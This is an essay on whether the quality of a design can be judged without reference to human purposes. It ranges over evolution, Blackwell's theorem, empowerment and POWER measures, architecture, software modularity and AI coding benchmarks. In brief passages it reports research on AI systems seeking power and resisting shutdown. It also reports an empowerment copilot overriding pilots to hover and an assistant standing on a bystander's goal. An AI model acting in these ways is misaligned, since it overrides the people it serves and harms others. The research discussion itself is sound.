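Living things are the best evidence that good design doesn't need a designer. Natural selection produced the heart's valves, which stop blood from flowing backwards, and its muscle, which contracts in a coordinated wave. Over hundreds of millions of years, animals whose hearts worked slightly better left more offspring, who inherited those hearts. One variant of an organ can therefore be called better than another if animals with it leave more descendants on average under the conditions they live in. The same standard applies to birds' nests, whose function, on Millikan's account, comes from this kind of history rather than from anything the bird intends.

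Using reproduction as the standard also avoids Vaesen's problem, at least for organs. A heart that pumped very well but poisoned the liver, or took too much food to grow, would leave its owner with fewer descendants. Side effects and the resources needed to grow an organ therefore count without anyone having to list them.

Millikan uses a mouse called Amos to show that the conditions have to be the right ones. She thinks the normal conditions for a mouse are roughly those in which mice have actually lived and in which their traits helped them to survive. If they were the conditions in which its design did best, they would include a world without cats and a drug in the water to prevent ageing. Millikan's conditions are facts about mice and their past, so no human purpose is needed to specify them.

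Some philosophers would say that natural selection sets no real standard, because it just happens and people project "good" and "bad" onto the results. Kroes and Meijers seem committed to something like this, since they hold that such judgements make sense only where there are intentions. This objection matters more for what the word "good" means than for whether a machine could do the ranking. Which of two hearts leads to more descendants was a fact before there were people. If a standard of quality only has to rank designs and identify failures, then some standards exist without any human purpose.

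The standard that makes a heart well designed doesn't refer to people, so not every standard of good design has to, but this one doesn't help us judge drugs. It would rank a contraceptive pill close to the bottom, although the pill is good because it prevents reproduction. Judging drugs by whether they let every organ perform its own function wouldn't help either. The function of clotting is to stop wounds from bleeding, and a daily aspirin is useful to some heart patients because it makes their blood worse at clotting.

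Bridges don't reproduce, but engineers copy their designs. By counting the copies, a system could learn which bridges people had chosen, but to find out whether they had chosen well, it would need to know what the bridges were supposed to carry and how safe they had to be. Vaesen's history of the screw gives an example of a design that spread for other reasons. Joseph Whitworth's standard screw thread of 1841 spread through Britain, and in 1864 the American engineer William Sellers changed the angle of the thread from 55 to 60 degrees and flattened its rounded tip. Sellers's version became the usual one in the United States because it was easier to make, and Vaesen says that it did not hold things together any better. A count of copied bridges would likewise favor designs that are cheap or easy to build, along with whatever else the people who paid for them wanted.

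## Can one thing be more useful than another whatever the purpose?

A system could compare the usefulness of two bridge designs without knowing what the bridge was for if it could show that one serves every purpose at least as well as the other, or serves purposes better on average. Usefulness would still depend on purposes, but the definition would cover all of them and so wouldn't have to name a human one. People already make some judgments this way. Almost anyone would agree that a steady electricity supply is more useful to a household than one that fails every evening, without knowing what the household uses it for.

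### Better for every purpose

Information is the clearest case. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 and 1953 exactly when one source of information is at least as useful as another to every decision maker. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the theorem as three conditions on two sources, each of which implies the other two.

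1. Y is a garbled version of X, meaning that someone who has X's results could produce Y's by altering them at random.
2. Any strategy that a person can follow with Y, they can also follow with X.
3. Every decision maker does at least as well with X as with Y, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever they stand to gain or lose.

The third condition, which *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) calls "global usefulness", covers every possible purpose. The first condition mentions no purposes, and a program could check it from two tables of probabilities, without any information about the people who will use the results.

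Garbling never helps, since anyone who wanted the garbled results could garble the original ones. It is harder to prove the converse, that if Y is not a garbling of X, then Y is more useful than X for some purpose. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves it with geometry. Each strategy fixes how likely each action is in each state of the world, so it corresponds to a point in space, and the strategies available with X form a solid shape without dents. If Y is not a garbling of X, some strategy available with Y lies outside that shape, and a plane can separate that strategy from the shape. The numbers that describe the plane then serve as payoffs for a decision in which Y does better.

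Suppose half the latches in a delivery are faulty. Test A gives the right result for 80% of the faulty latches and 80% of the sound ones. A clerk copies the results and reverses a quarter of them at random, so the copy is right 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65% of the time. Nobody could gain by using the copy instead of the original.

Test B never passes a faulty latch, but it passes only half of the sound ones. A dealer who just wants to sort the latches into two bins should use A, which sorts 80% of them correctly, while B sorts 75%. A builder who needs latches for fire exits might gain 1 from fitting a sound latch and lose 10 from fitting a faulty one. One in five of the latches that pass A is faulty, so fitting one is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 on average. The builder would do better to fit none of them, so A is worthless for this purpose. B passes a quarter of the latches, all of them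 sound, so it is worth 0.25 per latch delivered.

| Results used | Share sorted correctly | Value per latch for fire exits |
|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.80 | 0 |
| Clerk's copy of A | 0.65 | 0 |
| Test B | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Neither test is a garbling of the other. A passes some faulty latches and fails others, so the only way to alter its results so that no faulty latch passes is to fail every latch. If the loss from a faulty latch were 1 instead of 10, A would be worth 0.30 to the builder and B still 0.25. The ranking changes when the loss reaches 1.5, and the tests don't determine the loss. Most pairs of tests are like A and B, so someone has to supply a purpose to rank them.

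Whether one thing is more useful to "every decision maker" still depends on which decisions are included. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) considers decision problems that don't assume a single set of starting probabilities, and derives a looser condition. Y's table of probabilities must equal X's table multiplied by some matrix, but the matrix may contain negative numbers, so it need not describe a real garbling. Under this condition, A, B and even the clerk's copy rank equally.

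Engineers compare designs in a similar way. One design Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The later W&T Avery shop scale came close to dominating the earlier one, since it did the same job and was cheaper to make. Dominance becomes rare as the number of measures grows. If the measures are independent and there are no ties, the chance that one of two random designs dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^*k* for *k* measures, or one in two for two measures and one in 512 for ten.

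Someone also has to decide what goes on the list and whether higher or lower counts as better. Some fire doors have a metal link that holds them open and melts in a fire, letting them swing shut. A low melting point is good in the link but would be bad in the hinge. If the list covered every purpose, no object would dominate a different one, because any difference could suit somebody.

Information does not have this problem because its owner can ignore or garble it without effort, whereas nobody can turn a steel hinge into a link that melts. One object would dominate another in Blackwell's sense only if its owner could make it do everything the other does. An adjustable spanner comes close to dominating a fixed one, but it is heavier and more likely to slip.

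### Better on average

If no design is best for every purpose, one might still be best for most of them. The main warning against this idea is a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). It concerns methods of searching for a good design by testing one candidate after another. Let *f* be a way of assigning scores to the candidates, and *d* the list of scores that a method finds in its first *m* tests. For any two methods *a*₁ and *a*₂ that never test the same candidate twice,

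Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where both sums run over every possible *f*. Averaged over all ways of scoring the candidates, no method is better than any other, including random choice.

Suppose an engineer can fit a latch with a soft, medium or stiff spring, and each one either works or doesn't, so there are eight possible patterns of success and failure. Testing the soft spring and then the medium one finds a working spring in six of the eight patterns. So does testing the medium one first and trying the soft one only if the medium one fails. No other plan with two tests does better.

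But if both the soft and the stiff spring work, the medium one almost certainly does too. Ruling out the one pattern that breaks this rule leaves seven. The medium spring works in four of them and the soft one in only three, so the engineer should test the medium spring first. A fact about springs restored this ranking, without reference to what anyone wants. The theorem therefore shows that a search needs some restriction on what its target might be, but not that it needs human purposes.

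Averaging over all purposes is just as unhelpful for comparing finished objects. If every possible outcome gets a random score between 0 and 1, a good latch and a lump of brass each score 1/2 on average. An object that lets its owner choose between outcomes does better, because the owner can learn the scores before taking the best one. The average score of the best of *k* outcomes is *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 1/2 for one outcome, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. This suggests measuring an object's usefulness by how many options it gives its owner.

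### Counting options

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this sort called empowerment. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write it as

E(*s*) = max I(*A*; *S* | *s*),

where *s* is the present state, *A* is a sequence of actions of some fixed length and *S* is the state at the end of it. I is mutual information, which here means how much someone would learn about the final state by being told the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the actions could be chosen. The result is in bits, and one bit is the information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Engineers call the same quantity the capacity of a channel, with the world as the channel that carries a person's actions to their results.

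A door that opens whenever someone presses the lever, and otherwise stays shut, gives its user one bit. If a worn latch makes the door open or stick at random, the door gives its user none, even though it still opens half the time.

When each action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the user can reach in a given number of steps. Take a room divided into a three-by-three grid of cells, in which a person can stay put or move one cell up, down, left or right at each step. The person can reach three cells in one step from a corner and five from the centre, so empowerment is higher at the centre. In four steps, however, the person can reach all nine cells from either place, so empowerment is the same.

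Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, object to empowerment's arbitrary number of steps. In one of their examples the value depends on whether the number is odd or even, so it never settles down as the number grows. Their own measure, which they write as POWER, was meant for studying whether advanced AI systems would tend to gather resources and resist being switched off, but it applies to any agent. It averages over goals directly:

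POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*R* assigns a reward to each state, and *V* is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* itself because the agent did not choose to start there, and the factor at the front stops the total from growing without limit. E is the average over a distribution of possible rewards. The table below applies both measures to the nine-cell room, with an independent random reward between 0 and 1 for each state.

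| Measure | Corner | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, one step | 1.58 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Empowerment, two steps | 2.58 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Empowerment, four steps | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |
| POWER, γ close to 0 | 3/4 | 5/6 |
| POWER, γ close to 1 | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| Empowerment, one step, with a dial in the corner | 3.32 bits | 2.32 bits |

POWER still depends on a time horizon, because somebody has to choose the discount factor γ. The centre is better for an agent who cares only about the next step but no better for one who is willing to wait, and how long a person is willing to wait is part of what they want.

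The last row of the table adds a dial that does nothing. It has eight positions, and the person can set it in one move while standing in the corner. Each setting counts as a different state, so the corner now offers ten possible next states and ranks above the centre. Leaving the dial out of the description reverses the ranking again. An engineer would leave it out because nobody cares about it, which is a judgement about people's purposes.

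The distribution of rewards matters most. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only reward is at a dead end, the dead end has the highest possible POWER. They have a good reply to the charge that the choice of distribution is arbitrary. If the right branch of a fork contains a copy of everything on the left, plus something more, then swapping rewards between matching places turns any set of rewards that makes left better into one that makes right better. So right is at least as good for at least half of the ways of shuffling any set of rewards.

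This is probably the best argument for a ranking that does not depend on anyone's purpose. But it gives every shuffle equal weight, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some are more likely in practice than others. For example, parts can lie in a heap in far more ways than they can form a working latch, but hardly anyone wants a particular heap.

A move can also keep more options open and still be less useful for most goals. In another of their examples, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and a second leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first keeps more options open, but the second is better for two thirds of the evenly distributed rewards, because the first is a detour for most goals.

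An agent can dismiss a few options whatever the reward. If it can stay in either of two states, Turner and colleagues show that switching between them for ever is never the only best plan, because the agent could always do as well by staying in the better one. But the proof attaches rewards to single states, so it doesn't cover purposes that depend on a sequence of states. Someone designing the warning light on a level crossing, for example, wants the light to keep switching between on and off.

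### Helping without knowing the goal

Several groups have trained AI assistants to increase a person's options without working out what the person wants. Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that controls four doors. The person is too big to fit through door A, and door D leads to the same place as door C, so the robot opens only B and C.

In their first experiment, a simulated person on a grid was trapped by blocks that only the assistant could move. One version of the assistant tried to infer the person's goal from their movements. With the person in the centre and only two candidate goals, one of them correct, it succeeded every time. When every cell was a candidate, it succeeded in only half the trials, because it sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person then waited next to the block and gave no further clues. An assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded every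 time, though the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the assistant inferred the goal from two candidates.

Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a copilot program that couldn't see the landing site. To estimate empowerment quickly, they simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how widely the end points were spread. People landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training included a bonus for this spread, and 17% of the time when it didn't.

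This is good evidence that options help when added to a purpose, but not that they can replace one. Both copilots also received a reward for landing at the site, and the best weight for the bonus in tests with simulated pilots was only 0.001. When the researchers made the weight too large, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. Hovering makes sense if the aim is to keep the craft under control, but the pilots wanted to land.

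In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) used a measure they call effective empowerment, which is the influence a person actually has, given how they behave, rather than the most they could have. They tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game, by pairing their assistant with a program that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 39 when it inferred its partner's rewards.

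They also linked effective empowerment to what people want by proving that a person's average reward can't be too low if the assistant makes their effective empowerment high over a long enough horizon. But the average is over many possible people or goals, and the proof assumes that these are spread evenly over all the ways of distributing reward among the states. It therefore guarantees nothing to a particular person with a particular goal. In the researchers' example, a family that decides to have a child will have far fewer choices of where to go on holiday, so an assistant that protected the family's options might try to talk them out of having the child.

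The most practical version so far is a coding assistant called Empower. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, reasoned that programmers have little influence over a program while typing predictable code. Empower therefore learns to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To make each training example, the researchers took a program up to some point and used a language model to estimate the probability of the code that followed. The example is the longest stretch from the start of that code whose probability stays above a set threshold.

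In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would enjoy using Empower more than an ordinary model whose suggestions the researchers had capped at 20 tokens, or word fragments. The programmers accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other model's. Empower made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. The other model had received no extra training, so the study can't separate the benefit of empowerment from that of shorter suggestions or of training on similar programs. The programmers worked only on contest problems, which differ a good deal from everyday work.

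The method also measures how predictable a keystroke is, which only limits how much influence it can have. A predictable keystroke can't have much effect on the rest of the program, but an unpredictable one may have no effect at all. For example, it's hard to guess whether a programmer will call a variable "total" or "sum", but the choice hardly affects what the program does.

### Which options, and whose?

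*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways for a robot to assist someone who has one of four goals and three steps in which to reach it. The comparison uses empowerment, which here is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different histories the person can bring about. Under the first, the person can't reach any goal, but at each step can flip one of seven irrelevant switches or none. Eight options at each of three steps give 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. Under the second, the switches are frozen but the person can reach any of the goals. Only 13 histories are then possible, because the person either reaches one of four goals at one of three steps or never reaches any. That gives log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would choose the switches,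 and adding more switches would widen the gap.

Mutual information can also be the same for a working control and a scrambled one. If pressing a lever locks the door and releasing it opens the door, the mutual information is still one bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the same is true of how much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal. In their example, an observer learns 0.9 bits about which of two goals the person has, whether the person reaches the intended goal 90% of the time or never reaches it because someone has swapped the results.

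These examples were built to make the measures fail, so the researchers also tried 50,000 randomly generated situations, grouped into sets of 50, excluding useless switches and scrambled controls. Even so, empowerment and the information revealed about the goal agreed on the best situation in only 58% of the sets.

Their remedy is to measure whether people can get what they might want. They estimate the probability that a person would reach each goal on a list if they tried, then combine the probabilities. This handles the useless switches correctly, but only because someone wrote a list of goals that leaves them out. Someone also has to choose how to combine the probabilities, since one setting favours a fair chance at many goals and another near certainty about a few.

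Another choice is whose options to count. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 random grid layouts and trained the assistant to help only the user. Maximising the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

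An assistant that inferred the user's goal instead was no safer. When the assistant could also freeze the bystander for three steps, goal inference reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of layouts, compared with 27% for the empowerment assistant. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. Training the assistant on the equally weighted sum of both people's empowerment helped the bystander in about half of the layouts where there had been a problem, but the user collected significantly less reward. The researchers note that there is no correct answer about whom to favour.

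Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI systems should increase total human power, measured in a way that gives extra weight to avoiding inequality and risk. They cautiously suggest that this aim might be safer than maximising some direct measure of what people want. A follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), extends the idea to whole populations and criticises the older measure for leaving out people's limited rationality and whether they reach their goals. However, how much inequality to accept is a question about values, which counting states cannot answer.

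### The user who remains

None of these assistants has to know what the user wants, which is an advantage for anyone who hopes to keep human purposes out of a system. But each needs some account of what the user can do, and these accounts differ in how much they reveal about the user. Empowerment in its original form needs only a list of possible actions, such as moving one cell or pressing a lever. To see that door A is useless, the robot has to know how big the person is, but that information would hardly help anyone deceive them.

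Effective empowerment also requires the assistant to observe what people actually do. Myers and colleagues list this among their method's main limitations, since people's actions can be hard to observe. Empower relies on a language model to predict what a programmer will type next, and that model is a human model by Kumar and Garrabrant's definition. A domain-restricted system could use the list of possible actions without breaking its rules, but it couldn't use the programmer's predicted keystrokes.

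The list alone often gives the wrong answer. Turner and colleagues observe that there is always some lottery ticket that would win, yet it would be strange to say that a person therefore has the power to win the lottery. They suggest measuring power by the best plan an agent knows about instead of the best plan that exists. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise need a model of how a person would pursue each goal, and their guarantees hold for the real person only as far as that model is accurate.

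A door raises the same difficulty. Suppose a latch opens only when someone taps it seven times in a particular rhythm. Given enough time, it offers exactly the same options as a lever, because a hand can make the right taps. To determine that the lever is better, a system would have to take into account that people who come to an unfamiliar door don't know the rhythm.

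## Can design quality be read from structure alone?

Many designers think good design shows in the thing itself, although a drawing of the seven-tap latch doesn't show that visitors won't know the rhythm. An architect may look at a plan and say a building will be pleasant to live in, and a programmer may call a program badly organised without running it. If everything they notice is in the structure, a system could learn to detect it too, without a model of people.

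### Fit

The architect Christopher Alexander started from nearly the opposite view. His *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964) treats design as a search for fit between a form, which the designer controls, and its context, which the designer must accept. He compares this with the way engineers make a metal face flat. They don't have to measure flatness, but they do need a steel block that is already flat. They ink the block, rub the face against it and grind down the high spots that pick up ink.

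In architecture, the context a design must fit consists largely of human needs and demands. Alexander listed 141 requirements for a village of 600 people in India, worked out which ones affected each other, and grouped them so that a designer could deal with each group almost separately. A computer could do the grouping, but Alexander got the list by studying how the villagers lived.

In *The Evolution of Designs* (1979), Philip Steadman called Alexander's procedure paradoxical, because a designer can notice a misfit only by imagining a fairly definite form, yet Alexander wanted the form to emerge from the list of misfits. This seems right, since nobody would list "must not catch sleeves" as a requirement for opening doors without already having a lever with a free end in mind.

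### Life

Alexander later made a much stronger claim about structure, that every part of space, from a brick to a city, has a degree of life that is "well-defined, objectively existing, and measurable" (quoted in *Notes on "Notes on the Synthesis of Form"*, 2023). In *The Nature of Order* (2002–2005) he described fifteen geometric properties of things with a high degree of life, such as thick boundaries, local symmetries and parts at many different scales. *A New Kind of Beauty* (2013) gives the resulting rule that a structure is more beautiful the more densely the fifteen properties appear in it.

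Nikos Salingaros, a mathematician who worked with Alexander, had already tried to put a number on life in 1997. His formula is

*L* = *T* × *H*.

*T*, or "architectural temperature", is the sum of five scores for things like fine detail and strong colour. *H*, or harmony, is the sum of five scores for things like symmetry and repeated shapes. Each score runs from 0 to 2, so *L*, the product of *T* and *H*, runs from 0 to 100. A blank wall with *T* = 1 and *H* = 9 gets 9, and so does a colourful heap of rubble with *T* = 9 and *H* = 1. A building with 6 for both gets 36. But Salingaros assigned the scores by eye, so the formula combines a person's judgements rather than replacing them.

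Bin Jiang, a geographer, went further in *Wholeness as a Hierarchical Graph to Capture the Nature of Space* (2015). He represents each distinct part of a pattern as a point, with arrows to the parts it supports, and scores the parts with PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. A part scores highly if high-scoring parts point to it. For the pattern as a whole, he counts how many times it divides into a few large things and many small ones. Suppose the front of a house has ten openings, with widths of 1 metre, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. Their average width is 0.29 metres, and only three are wider. The average of those three is 0.61 metres, and only one is wider. These two divisions give the pattern three levels, whereas ten identical openings would have one.

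A program can compare the numbers of small and large parts without any information about people, but a smashed window also has far more small pieces than large ones. An essay in Buildings and Cities adds a second law, that the parts at each scale should be more or less similar, but splinters of the same size look fairly similar too. Broken glass may lack others of the fifteen properties, but a defence on those grounds requires showing that these fifteen are the right ones.

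### What the scores were checked against

The evidence that the fifteen properties are the right ones comes from people's reactions. Alexander would show someone two objects, such as a salt shaker and a ketchup bottle, and ask which was the better picture of their own self. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Nature of Order*, he shows that people almost always agree on which buildings have more life. *Alexander's Wholeness as the Scientific Foundation of Sustainable Urban Design and Planning* (2019) cites a master's thesis with "Using Human Beings as a Measuring Instrument" in its title. *Beautimeter* (2024) uses GPT, OpenAI's language model, to assess buildings and cities on the fifteen properties. Because GPT learned from human writing, this method replaces a panel of people with a model of what people say.

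Alexander and the psychologist Susan Carey tested a simpler measure in *Subsymmetries* (1968). They used the 35 possible strips of seven squares with three black and four white. For each strip, they counted the stretches of two or more squares that read the same in both directions. A strip with its three black squares together at one end has nine such stretches. One that runs white, white, black, white, black, black, white has five. The count predicted fairly well how simple a strip seemed to people. Anyone can check the count, but it measures simplicity only because human eyes and memories respond to local symmetry.

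Alexander, replying to a review by William Saunders of Harvard, called his criterion of architectural value scientific and said that it rested on 27 years of recorded observation. His best defence is that people's responses may detect a property that isn't itself about people. People judged heat by touch before there were thermometers, though heat isn't a fact about skin. But thermometer readings also predict other things, such as when water boils. A measure of life in buildings would need similar success, for example in predicting which buildings stay dry or last longest. Agreement between people isn't enough, because it may depend on human perception, as it does with sugar, which almost everyone finds sweet but cats can't taste.

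The agreement is also incomplete. In a public debate with Alexander in 1982, the architect Peter Eisenman said that some people, himself included, feel a need for disharmony. Mehaffy (2019), in *Assessing Alexander's Later Contributions to a Science of Cities*, reports that early critics judged *The Nature of Order* a speculative failure, though he considers it the logical culmination of Alexander's work. Jiang also notes the complaint that "life" is subjective and that little experimental evidence supports the theory.

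### Hiding what will change

Programmers have a more modest version of the same hope. They divide large programs into modules, parts that different people can write separately. Coupling is how much one module depends on the details of another, and cohesion is how closely the contents of a module belong together. The usual advice is to keep coupling low and cohesion high. Software can count the references between modules, but a program written as one giant module would have none, and judging cohesion requires a standard for what belongs together.

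The computer scientist David Parnas proposed a standard for dividing programs into modules in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). His example is a program that indexes lines of text under every word. It moves the first word of a line to the end and repeats this until each word has been at the front. From "doors need latches" it also produces "need latches doors" and "latches doors need". It then lists all the versions alphabetically.

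Parnas divides this program in two ways. The first has a module for each step of the work (reading the lines, making the shifted versions, sorting them and printing the index) and a fifth that runs the other four. The modules share tables in memory, so they all depend on how those tables are arranged. In the second, a separate module stores the lines, and the others can get a character only by calling that module with the character's position, such as the third character of the second word of line 7. The shifting and sorting modules keep their methods private in the same way. Parnas then considers five changes that somebody might want to make.

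| Change | Modules to edit, first division | Modules to edit, second division |
|---|---|---|
| Read a new input format | 1 | 1 |
| Stop keeping every line in memory | 5 | 1 |
| Pack characters into memory differently | 5 | 1 |
| Store shifted lines in full instead of pointing to the originals | 3 | 1 |
| Sort entries only when someone needs them | at least 2 | 1 |

The expected amount of editing is Σ *pᵢnᵢ*, where *nᵢ* is the number of modules that change *i* affects and *pᵢ* is how many times someone is likely to make that change. The program's structure determines *n* but not *p*. If the input format changes nine times and nothing else does, each division needs nine edits. If the packing also changes once, the totals become 14 and 10.

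Which division is better depends partly on whether anyone expects the program to change. The second is at least as good for every change in the table, but Parnas warns that it can run much more slowly unless the programmers take care, because its modules call each other so often. Someone who was sure that the program would never change would therefore have a reason to prefer the first. Parnas advises starting with a list of the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then designing each module to hide one of them from the other modules, so the design is good relative to that list.

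Some items on such a list concern machines, such as cheaper memory, which makes it less important to pack characters tightly. Others depend on people, such as whether the library supplying the titles will adopt a new format. An engineer could give a domain-restricted system the whole list without saying who would want the changes or why. Without the list, the system could calculate how far each change would spread, but not which changes to prepare for.

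Parnas's reasoning also explains a verdict that might otherwise look like a matter of taste. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the company Cognition's test of AI-written code. One task was to send every warning in a program through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error display. Users would see the same text either way, but the solution failed because it depended on the function always writing to the error display. If someone later changed the function to save warnings in a file, the file would contain only their first lines.

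### Code that people can follow

People have to understand a program before they can change it. Cyclomatic complexity, the oldest popular measure of how hard code is to understand, essentially counts the separate paths through it. In 2017 the company SonarSource introduced Cognitive Complexity, which adds a point for each break in the code's linear flow, such as a loop or an if statement, and extra points when one is inside another.

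The two measures can disagree. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) compares a loop that contains a test with a plain list of three alternatives. On the older measure the loop scores 2 and the list scores 3, so the list appears harder. On Cognitive Complexity the loop scores 3 and the list scores 1. The extra points for nesting make sense because human readers have to remember the outer condition while working out the inner one, which is not a difficulty for a computer. The points can reflect human limits without mentioning people, as the heights in the rules for door handles do.

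Muñoz Barón and his colleagues tested the measure on data from ten earlier studies, covering 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations. If the measure works, higher scores should go with longer reading times, lower ratings for clarity and fewer correct answers.

| What the studies recorded | Studies | Pieces of code | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
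| Ratings of how easy the code was | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correct answers about the code | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Brain activity, as a sign of concentration | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

A correlation of 0.54 corresponds to about 29% of the variation in time. Some of that may come from length, since longer code usually has more loops and takes longer to read. The weak result for correct answers is limited evidence against the measure, because people may have answered correctly by spending more time on the difficult code.

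Other measures did worse. Simone Scalabrino and colleagues compared 121 of them with the performance of 63 professional developers on 50 pieces of Java code. Some of these measured documentation or the developers' experience. Muñoz Barón and colleagues report that only one of the 121 correlated even weakly with time, at 0.11, and that the strongest correlation with ratings was −0.13. Another group reanalysed the data and found that combinations of code measures had a small but significant correlation with understanding.

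Better statistics probably won't close the whole gap. If someone replaced every name in a program with random letters, so that "price" became "qx", the program would run as before and its Cognitive Complexity would stay the same, but a person would find it much harder to read. How much the names help depends on the reader's knowledge of English and of prices, which isn't part of the program's structure.

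### Passing tests and passing review

The rapid growth of AI-written code has led to a more direct comparison between mechanical checks and human judgement. In open-source projects, maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge into the main program. Most evaluations of AI coding have instead relied on automatic checks. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 real problems from Python projects. A solution passes if the tests that accompanied the original human repair succeed and the program's older functions still work.

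*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them, and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written repairs that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. After METR corrected for this, the AI systems' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their test score.

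Taste doesn't explain all of this gap. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, but others because they didn't fix the problem or broke something else. More thorough tests could catch these functional errors without any model of the maintainers. The AI systems were also released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and they had no chance to revise their work after comments, as human contributors usually do. An earlier METR comparison used much larger changes, but it covered only 18 tasks, and METR's own staff reviewed the work.

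Tests can also be too strict. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, and in 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a program that met the description would fail if its author had chosen another name. In another analysis, OpenAI explains that people write such tests to check one particular change, not to define what any solution must do.

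METR found only one problem out of 27 in which a correct solution failed the tests. OpenAI later found 82 flawed problems, about 16% of the full 500, but it deliberately looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are most likely. The two results are therefore compatible.

FrontierCode tries to measure what maintainers would accept. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and the marking criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are mechanical. If an AI writes a new test for a bug, the test must fail on the unrepaired program, since otherwise it would not detect the bug. Others limit how many lines or files a change may touch. But for readability and local custom, a language model compares the change with the maintainer's written description, and so serves as a model of the maintainer's judgement.

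Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, added stricter criteria and larger tasks. Of the models Cognition tested for the release, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. A solution that fails any essential criterion gets zero, and the others get a weighted score that includes less important matters such as style, so these figures are not the share of changes a maintainer would merge.

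Cognition says models now follow long, careful instructions very well but have trouble with unstated requirements. Some of these requirements concern the program itself. For example, a good programmer who is asked to fix a bug also fixes the same bug in similar code nearby. Others are customs, such as reusing the project's existing functions. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference answer differs from the change the project merged, and when Cognition reviewed the merged changes, it often found cases the maintainers had missed. A maintainer's approval is therefore another proxy for good code, though it covers much that tests leave out.

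### Changing the user

One way to sort these measures is to keep the purpose the same, replace the human user with a machine, and check whether the ranking of designs changes.

| Measure | Effect of replacing the person with a machine |
|---|---|
| Weight, running speed, absence of crashes | The ranking usually stays the same |
| Number of modules that a change affects | The count stays the same, but each edit may cost less |
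| Depth of nesting, clear names, local custom | The ranking may change |
| Height of a handle and the force it needs | The ranking depends on the machine's reach and strength |
| Symmetry and "life" | Nobody has shown that the ranking would matter |

The measures in the first row come closest to being counterexamples to the objection. Cognition quotes a task from another coding test that requires software to match networks at least 5,000 times faster than an existing library and give the same answers. A program can check both conditions, and the faster version is faster for everyone who runs it on the same machine. But whether a lighter design is better still depends on its purpose, since a heavy door may keep out noise better than a light one.

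The second row applies to programs as well as people, because any maintainer that sometimes makes mistakes has a reason to prefer changes that affect fewer modules. This reason is weaker for a maintainer that can rewrite and check the whole index program in a minute.

The measures in the third row depend most on who maintains the code, and who maintains it is already changing. METR warns that open-source projects may change their standards as AI agents write and review more of the code. An agent that never loses track of an outer condition would have little reason to avoid deep nesting. It might still prefer "price" to "qx", because it learned to program from code that people wrote for each other.

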